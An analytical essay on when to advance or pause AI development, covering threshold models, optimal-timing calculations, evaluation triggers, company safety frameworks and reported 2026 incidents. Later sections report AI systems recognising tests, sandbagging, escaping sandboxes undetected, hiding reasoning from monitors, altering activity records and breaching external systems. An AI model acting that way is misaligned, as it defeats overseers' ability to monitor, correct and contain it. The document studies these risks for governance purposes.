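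Effective compute, the computing power used to train a model adjusted for improvements in algorithms, is the easiest measure to plan with because a company chooses most of it before training begins. But it is an imperfect guide to danger, because two models with the same effective compute can have very different abilities if their developers trained them on different tasks or gave them different tools.

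Capability is closer to the cause of any harm, but developers can measure it only after building the model, so a company that sets a capability limit may find that it has already passed that limit.

The level can be defined as capability minus safeguards, the amount by which a model's abilities exceed people's means of controlling it. Better security can then lower the level without making the model less useful. Fudenberg and Koh get the same effect by treating capability as the level and letting the safe level rise with safety research. Their version is usually clearer because it separates the source of the gains from the source of the safety.

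### Which rule fits

| Question | Likely answer for AI | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Does a crossing show at once? | An open attack would, but hidden or gradual loss of control would not | The marginal rule if it shows, otherwise a count of the legacy |
| Can one retreat? | Yes, while the developer has the only copy and can shut it down | Pausing to watch after each step, and a fixed limit before any release that nobody can reverse |
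| Does the threshold move? | Yes, in both directions | Advancing no faster than safety improves |
| Can the safety margin be measured? | Only in part | Certified steps where possible, warning signals elsewhere |
| Is anyone else advancing? | Yes | Limits that rivals can check |

People disagree most about whether anyone would notice AI crossing the threshold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that everyone in Washington would know if someone had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that a superintelligent system with harmful goals might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some event triggers an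 irreversible collapse.

If either of them is right, a few quiet months after a release are weak evidence of safety, and a company has to allow for the possibility that its existing models have already crossed the threshold. That possibility does not justify advancing out of fatalism, because a more capable system would probably do more damage after a crossing.

A developer can switch off a model that only it holds, but it cannot recall a model once other people have copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing the weights may not make crossing the threshold any more likely on the day of release, but it removes the option of going back, so the acceptable risk is lower than for a step the developer can undo.

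### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as people stay in a situation, and the yearly chance of a nuclear war is one example. Transition risk comes once, from moving to a new situation. The chance that a newly launched AI system proves uncontrollable is mostly a transition risk.

In the 0-to-100 case all the risk is transition risk, so the planner can stop anywhere and be safe. State risk makes stopping dangerous too. It includes dangers unrelated to AI, some of which a more capable system might reduce, and dangers from AI systems already in use. A pause postpones the transition risk, and reduces it if safety improves in the meantime, but it exposes people to the state risk for longer.

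### Ten doublings

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten doublings of effective compute, and a crossing would be apparent immediately. Each safe doubling adds 1 to the payoff. A crossing subtracts D, and the doubling that causes it adds nothing. As in the 0-to-100 case, the risk rises with each safe doubling, from 1/10 for the first to 1/9 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on.

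After k safe doublings, the next one is worth on average

(9 − k − D) / (10 − k),

so the developer should continue while D is below 9 − k.

| Doubling | Chance of crossing | Worth taking if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 9 |
| 2nd | 11% | 8 |
| 3rd | 12.5% | 7 |
| 5th | 17% | 5 |
| 6th | 20% | 4 |
| 8th | 33% | 2 |
| 10th | 100% | Never worth taking |

If a catastrophe would cause a loss equal to the value of four doublings, five doublings are justified and a sixth would break even. Planning for five carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and yields an average net gain worth 1.5 doublings. If the loss would exceed the value of nine doublings, none is justified.

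The answer changes if there may be no threshold. If the chance of there being none is one half, the first doubling carries a 5 percent risk and the tenth a 9 percent risk. All ten doublings are then justified if the loss is below 10, and the first is ruled out only if the loss is above 19.

The result also depends on whether the planner spreads the probability evenly over doublings or over amounts of compute. Ten doublings multiply effective compute by 1,024. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any amount of compute in that range, half the probability falls in the last doubling and only 0.1 percent in the first. A loss of 20 then justifies six doublings, whereas under the original prior it justified none. Either prior can be defended as treating all possibilities equally, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

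Suppose the threshold is no longer fixed, and safety work raises it by one doubling a year, wherever it is. A developer who has completed five safe doublings knows that the threshold lies beyond the fifth. A year later it must lie beyond the sixth, so the sixth is safe. The developer can keep advancing at this pace without learning where the threshold is, but has to know how far safety work has moved it, which is also hard to measure.

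The threshold can also fall. An unchanged model may become dangerous if users find ways around its safeguards or connect it to more important systems.

### Three years or eighteen

A different calculation suits a single large step, such as launching the first superintelligence, where the question is when to take it. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year as safety improves. If the background risk from everything else is m a year, the chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

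e^(−mt) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.2t)).

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of surviving both, background risk 2.5% a year | Chance of surviving both, background risk 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 11% | 83% | 89% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 76% | 96% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 47% | 97% |

The best wait is about 3 years in one case and about 18 in the other. If launch risk falls at rate r, the planner should launch once that risk has dropped to m/(m + r), because after that another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes.

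A background risk of 2.5 percent is roughly the yearly risk of death for someone who can expect to live another 40 years. The 0.1 percent figure represents the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI. People who want to maximise their own chance of seeing a successful launch should therefore wait 3 years, while people who want humanity to survive should wait 18, even if the two groups agree about how dangerous AI is.

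Some estimates of the background risk are even lower. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which draws on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. At that rate, the best wait in the example is about 41 years. The paper also estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce AI risk by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. This comparison covers natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, but not engineered pandemics, whose risk would be a reason to wait less.

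### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model offers only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

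(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. This is the break-even risk for a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure says nothing about launching now compared with launching later. For that, Bostrom lets the launch risk start at p₀ and fall at a rate r, while people die at a rate of m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The best wait is

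t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The waiting example uses the same formula with m₁ set to zero. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results, in years.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 15.5 |
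| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader found this error by recalculating. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly, and waiting achieves little when it hardly improves.

Other assumptions can greatly change these waits. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the planner should launch at once in the basic model, but wait 29 years if each future year of life counts for 3 percent less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the planner should launch at once even with this discount.

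The risk that remains at launch can be very high. In a version of the model with some risk aversion, if launching now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait 8.4 years and then launch with the risk at 21 percent.

Safety may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system but before they deploy it fully, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the following year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Bostrom summarizes the strategy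 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios, the planner should hurry through the earlier period to reach the one when safety improves fastest.

This strategy requires the system to be reasonably safe while researchers study it. If the threshold can be crossed during training or internal testing, the pause comes too late. An unreleased OpenAI system helped break into Hugging Face in 2026, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The developer must also be able to stop after hurrying to build the system, and rivals may make that difficult.

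Bostrom gives many ways a pause could do harm. If people pause too early and it seems pointless, they may be less willing to pause later. Work may move to less careful developers. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capability may jump when it ends, and a large jump can overshoot a threshold by more than several small steps would. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause and take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

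### Tests that a dangerous system can pass

In another model, Bostrom assumes nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. He gives equal probability to seven starting levels of catastrophe risk: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r, so one with a 20 percent risk has an 80 percent chance of passing.

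The first test is very informative. Before it, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 percent. Ignoring any safety improvements, a pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and a failure raises it to about 80 percent. A second pass in a row lowers the average only from about 20 percent to 12 percent. Passes soon rule out the worst systems, but they hardly distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. Even five passes in a row multiply the odds in favour of the safer system by only (0.9/0.8)⁵, or about 1.8.

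With tests, the planner launches once the results are good enough, rather than on a date fixed in advance. The table compares this policy with the best fixed pause in three of Bostrom's scenarios. The second column shows the yearly fall in risk during the five-year phase after the initial burst of progress.

| When the system exists | Later safety progress | Average wait without and with tests | Average launch risk without and with tests |
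|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% a year | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% |
| Now | 10% a year | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% |
| In five years | 10% a year | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% |

In the middle row, testing makes the planner better off but raises the average risk, because good results lead to earlier launches. Diekert and colleagues found that early warnings can have the same effect when people use an ecosystem. The benefit of testing is small in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, at most 3.6 percent of expected value, partly because his tests are infrequent and weak. But he also treats the results as independent, whereas a system that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass every one and still be dangerous.

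### Objections to Bostrom, and his replies

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Häggström finds this reckless, and points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about the far future. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think counting only living people is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about all possible future people.

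Even a modest concern for future generations changes his results. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts the launch risk from about 19 percent to 6 percent and lowers people's remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008.

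Consent is a separate problem, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the model leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences, such as a preference that the world not end. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. Bostrom answered that his analysis can inform the choice whoever ought to make it, and that the actual decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not address Häggström's concern about who has the right to impose the risk.

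Other critics said that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through medical research or cryonics, which means preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people have chosen cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. The paper does model a case where mortality falls sharply before the launch. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years at a lower discount rate. The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so its main results leave out most of the breakthrough's value.

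### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), compares extinction with economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption at a rate g but carries a constant extinction risk of δ for each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

g > δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This is the marginal rule with δ as the hazard rate and v(c) as the loss. The hazard stays constant, but the loss grows, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

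Jones estimates v(c) at about 6 for the United States today by dividing the value of a year of life, $250,000, by yearly consumption of about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, society should not use it at all when the yearly risk is above 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. The table shows the best policy when the risk is 1 percent. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

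| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so growth can raise well-being without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper bound, however much consumption grows.

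These figures also help estimate the loss in the ten-doublings example. If each doubling of effective compute permanently raised consumption by 10 percent, the loss from human extinction would equal the benefit of about 60 doublings. The next doubling would then be worthwhile only if its risk were below about 1.6 percent.

In Jones's second model, the risk from AI is taken once, and AI may lengthen lives as well as raise growth. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halves mortality, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because longer life does not lose value as extra consumption does. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only growth, but can raise it above 90 percent if AI reduces mortality for all future generations.

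Most of the very high risks that Jones and Bostrom find acceptable therefore depend on AI making people live much longer. Both also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the maximum risk he finds acceptable.

He also leaves out safety research that could reduce the risk during a delay. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds this possibility. His original code had an error that could make it miss the best policy. In the corrected version, from August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

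### When standing still is dangerous

In Jones's models, society faces no extinction risk if it does not use AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this assumption is wrong if dangerous technologies already exist. New technology may then reduce risk by providing solutions, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

If the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology A, and s(A) is the speed at which society passes through that level, the total risk is

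X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Stopping permanently at a level with any yearly risk makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

Transition risk, by contrast, depends in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model on speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed, just as small steps are no safer than large ones when the threshold is fixed. If ζ is above 1, making several advances at once is more dangerous than making them one after another.

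Suppose society has to pass through ten dangerous levels to reach safety, and state risk is 1 percent a year. Suppose also that the transition risk per level is proportional to speed (ζ = 2) and is 4 percent at a speed of one level a year.

| Levels passed per year | State risk per level | Transition risk per level | Chance of catastrophe over all ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% | 65% |
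| 0.25 | 4% | 1% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 8% | 57% |

The safest speed is one level every two years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces total risk.

This is weaker support for faster AI development than it may seem, because the 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concerns a speed-up in all sectors, including defences against AI. Speeding up AI alone could add to the transition risk without shortening the dangerous period, unless AI itself provides the defences.

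Their result also depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. If policy instead improves on a fixed schedule, faster growth can turn a reasonable chance of survival into certain catastrophe. For AI, the effect of faster scaling depends on whether safety research is limited more by time or by access to capable models. If researchers need several years whatever models they have, faster scaling leaves them less prepared at each level of capability. If they learn mainly from the most capable systems, as Bostrom expects, slowing down before those systems exist helps much less.

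## Using AI evaluations as warning signals and stopping triggers

AI developers use capability evaluations to decide whether to release a model, train a more powerful one or stop. In a typical evaluation, the model attempts a test version of a dangerous task, such as breaking into a copy of a protected computer network, and evaluators record how often it succeeds. The evaluation misses a dangerous ability if the model has it but does not show it in the test. It gives a false alarm if the model succeeds in the test but could not do comparable harm outside it.

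Nobody can calculate the error rates from past cases, because there is no large group of AI models that went on to cause catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that progress has been too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Researchers can still study each cause of error separately.

### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

One cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, through better instructions, tools, extra training or more attempts. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who tries 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

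A test result can also go out of date even if the model does not change. Ziosi and colleagues note that the abilities of frontier systems depend on their context, instructions and connected tools. Users who build better tools after release may therefore find abilities that the model's evaluators did not.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Deliberately hiding an ability is called sandbagging. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarises findings by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This does not mean the model acted on the thought, but evaluators who want to compare runs with and without it have only 40 runs in every 1,000 without it.

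Short tests can miss failures that appear only in long tasks. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of taking a harmful action at each step, a 50-step test has about a 5 percent chance of showing one, but a 5,000-step task has a 99 percent chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks found new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new evaluations.

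### Reasoning that leaves no visible trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitoring program can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this method alongside others, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might become harder. That December, AISI published its measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), which found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

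| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer model that AISI did not identify) |

In the sandbox test, AISI told the models to try to escape an isolated environment that limited what they could reach, and the monitor had access only to their actions, not their reasoning. For a monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would lower a 10 percent risk to 1.7 percent if the miss rate were 15 percent, but only to 5 percent if the miss rate were 45 percent.

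AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning was still readable at the time.

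Despite these results, AISI thinks monitoring still works well against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A developer who measured a monitor's miss rate on last year's models should therefore measure it again before relying on the monitor.

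### When passing a test does not mean real harm

Tests can exaggerate danger because they leave out obstacles. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 80 percent of the time, but a real attacker must also gain access to the target and avoid detection, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The real attack then succeeds only about 7 percent of the time.

The sandbox escape rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the other runs, or about 16 percent of all runs. The lower figure is more relevant if refusals are dependable, and the higher one if someone could train or persuade the model not to refuse. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the released model would escape from a well-protected system.

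False alarms do less harm if the first response to a warning is modest. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to assume new models could pose a high risk, instead of waiting for proof. In August 2026, OpenAI increased its monitoring of Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Further evaluations supported the warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

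Some abilities clearly carry over from tests to real systems. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so a developer can no longer dismiss success in hacking tests just because the tests are artificial.

### Can developers forecast dangerous abilities?

Broad measures of ability have followed fairly smooth trends. In 2025, METR estimated that the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A trend like this helps a developer decide when to test, but a specific dangerous ability can still seem to appear suddenly.

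One reason is that many dangerous tasks require a long series of successful steps. The table shows the chance of completing a 50-step task without error.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

An evaluator who counts only completed tasks sees almost no progress until the success rate at each step passes 90 percent, and then sees a rapid rise. Measuring each step separately shows steady improvement much earlier, but only if the evaluator knows which steps matter, and a more capable model may complete the task in a different way.

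Other jumps are harder to explain this way. In AISI's maths test, the hardest problems solved without written working went from 6 minutes to 40, with no tested model in between. If a developer had set a trigger at 10 minutes, every earlier model would have stayed below it, and Astra would have reached four times that level.

Forecasts can also be right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed, as AISI's team found with monitoring. OpenAI went from planning for high-risk models to identifying its first critical one in less than nine months. The evidence is good enough to schedule tests and prepare safeguards in advance, but a certified step requires a firm limit on how fast danger can grow, which the evidence does not provide.

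### Where to put the trigger

A trigger is the test result at which a developer must act. It has to lie well below the danger level, because the model may keep improving before anyone notices and responds. The size of this buffer has three parts:

1. Growth between tests. A model may fall just short of the trigger at one test and go well past it before the next.
2. The likely underestimate. The model may be more capable than the test shows.
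3. Growth while the developer responds, for example while staff check the result and decide what to do.

The parts are easiest to add in orders of magnitude of effective compute, where each order of magnitude is a tenfold increase. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase needs log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, for growth between tests. Suppose also that weak elicitation hides 0.5, about as much as a threefold increase in effective compute, and that growth continues by another 0.3, or a doubling, during the response. These last two figures are only illustrative. The buffer is then

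0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4,

so the trigger must be at about one twenty-fifth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test and sets it off at the next, by which time its measured level is 0.6 above the trigger. Its true level is another 0.5 higher, and it reaches the danger level just as the response takes effect.

| Case | Buffer | Trigger, as a share of the danger level |
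|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.4 | 1/25 |
| Tests at every doubling | 1.1 | 1/13 |
| Growth stops as soon as the alarm sounds | 1.1 | 1/13 |
| Both of these changes | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| Tests hide 1.0 instead of 0.5 | 1.9 | 1/79 |

Stopping growth during the response helps as much as testing twice as often, and may be easier. The underestimate is the hardest part to reduce, because evaluators do not know what they failed to elicit. They can estimate it roughly by having a separate team try to improve on their results, but both teams may miss the same ability.

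A buffer measured in compute can become too small if progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by 0.3 orders of magnitude in about 3.6 months. If growth accelerates to thirtyfold a year, a response that still takes 3.6 months needs a buffer of 0.44 orders of magnitude. The buffer also does not cover gains that come without more training compute, such as those from better tools, so a developer needs to test at regular intervals as well as at fixed increases in compute.

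The calculation assumes that the developer knows where the danger begins. If the developer knows only a range, the cautious choice is to subtract the buffer from its lower end. If the current model is one order of magnitude below that end and the buffer is 1.4 orders of magnitude, the trigger is 0.4 orders of magnitude below the current model, so the developer should respond now without waiting for the next test.

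Early triggers also cause more false alarms, because a model at the trigger may be far from dangerous. One remedy is to use two triggers. The lower one would start more frequent and thorough testing, which shrinks the necessary buffer, and the higher one would stop further training.

### What company frameworks require

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that link test results to safeguards. In an early guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted nine company policies with capability thresholds.

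In the first versions of their frameworks, OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The safety buffer has to cover this growth between tests. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so fourfold growth would leave only a factor of 1.5 to cover both the tests' underestimate of capabilities and growth during the response.

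The thresholds also have different names and consequences. Anthropic set safety levels, each with stricter security and deployment standards than the one before. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels and planned tests that would give warning before a model reached them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold during development, the company must have safeguards even if it never plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

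OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. Six months is a long time between reviews if effective compute grows tenfold a year, because that growth would use up 0.5 orders of magnitude of a buffer. The framework also requires a revised report if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk.

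Outsiders find it hard to predict what AI companies will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could improve their scores substantially without new science. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than it has promised.

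The language about pausing is the most serious weakness for a stopping rule. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider", and that it was unclear who could make or veto the decision to pause. No company scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. They recommend building safety margins into the thresholds because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

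### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic also considered the science of evaluation too immature to establish clearly whether a model had crossed some thresholds.

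The first argument raises the same rivalry problem that "Pacing the Frontier" later asked governments to help solve. It is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would be enough, but removing the commitment also gives rivals less reason to expect restraint. The second argument supports a larger buffer at least as well as it supports more discretion, because if tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a developer who continues until the answer is clear may learn it too late.

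OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary.

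AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially since risks now emerge during development, before release. Triggers therefore have to apply during training too, as OpenAI's Critical threshold does.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had slowed down once before its September pause. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs of Astra's hacking abilities, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also delayed its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided more evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

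In the same announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alarms, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule requires staff to justify continuing, which makes sense even if most alarms are false, because a short pause does far less harm than a serious breach. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

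The next alarm came on the weekend of 19–20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the July incident were insufficient. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, staff who could not dismiss the alarm should have paused the run by the 45th minute.

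OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was triggered by an actual breach rather than a high score on a capability evaluation, so the signal came after the safeguards had failed. Detection was fairly quick, and most of the delay came from the response. A failure like this increases the third part of the buffer calculation, growth during the response, even if the tests are accurate.

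Eight days into the pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

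On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these flaws allowed OpenAI to strengthen its defences, but the tests do not show how many flaws remain, especially if the next model is more capable than the ones used for testing.

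In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, training takes place offline, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research jobs also have a mechanism that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If detection again took 15 minutes and the order followed at once, a model would run for about 16 minutes after a breach, instead of 2 hours and 45 minutes. Detection would take up most of that time, so speeding it up would save far more than a faster shutdown.

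In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it suspended its riskiest evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the incident report listed three changes to make before those evaluations resumed: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how AISI designed the tests. By 1 October, AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Because it had named the conditions in advance, outsiders could compare what it did with what it had promised.

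### The formal rules behind company practice

| Practice | Closest rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A safe boundary | The range where danger may begin, and the loss |
| Stronger safeguards at each threshold | Advancing no faster than safety improves | How far each safeguard moves the danger level |
| Tests at fixed increases in compute | A warning signal with a buffer | Known error rates, and protection against sudden jumps |
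| Small training runs before a large one | Certified steps | A limit on how much danger can grow between the two |
| Pausing unless staff can dismiss an alarm | A response fixed in advance | A guarantee that the shutdown works, and clear conditions for resuming |
| Making a pause depend on rivals | A best response to rivals | The loss to people outside the companies |

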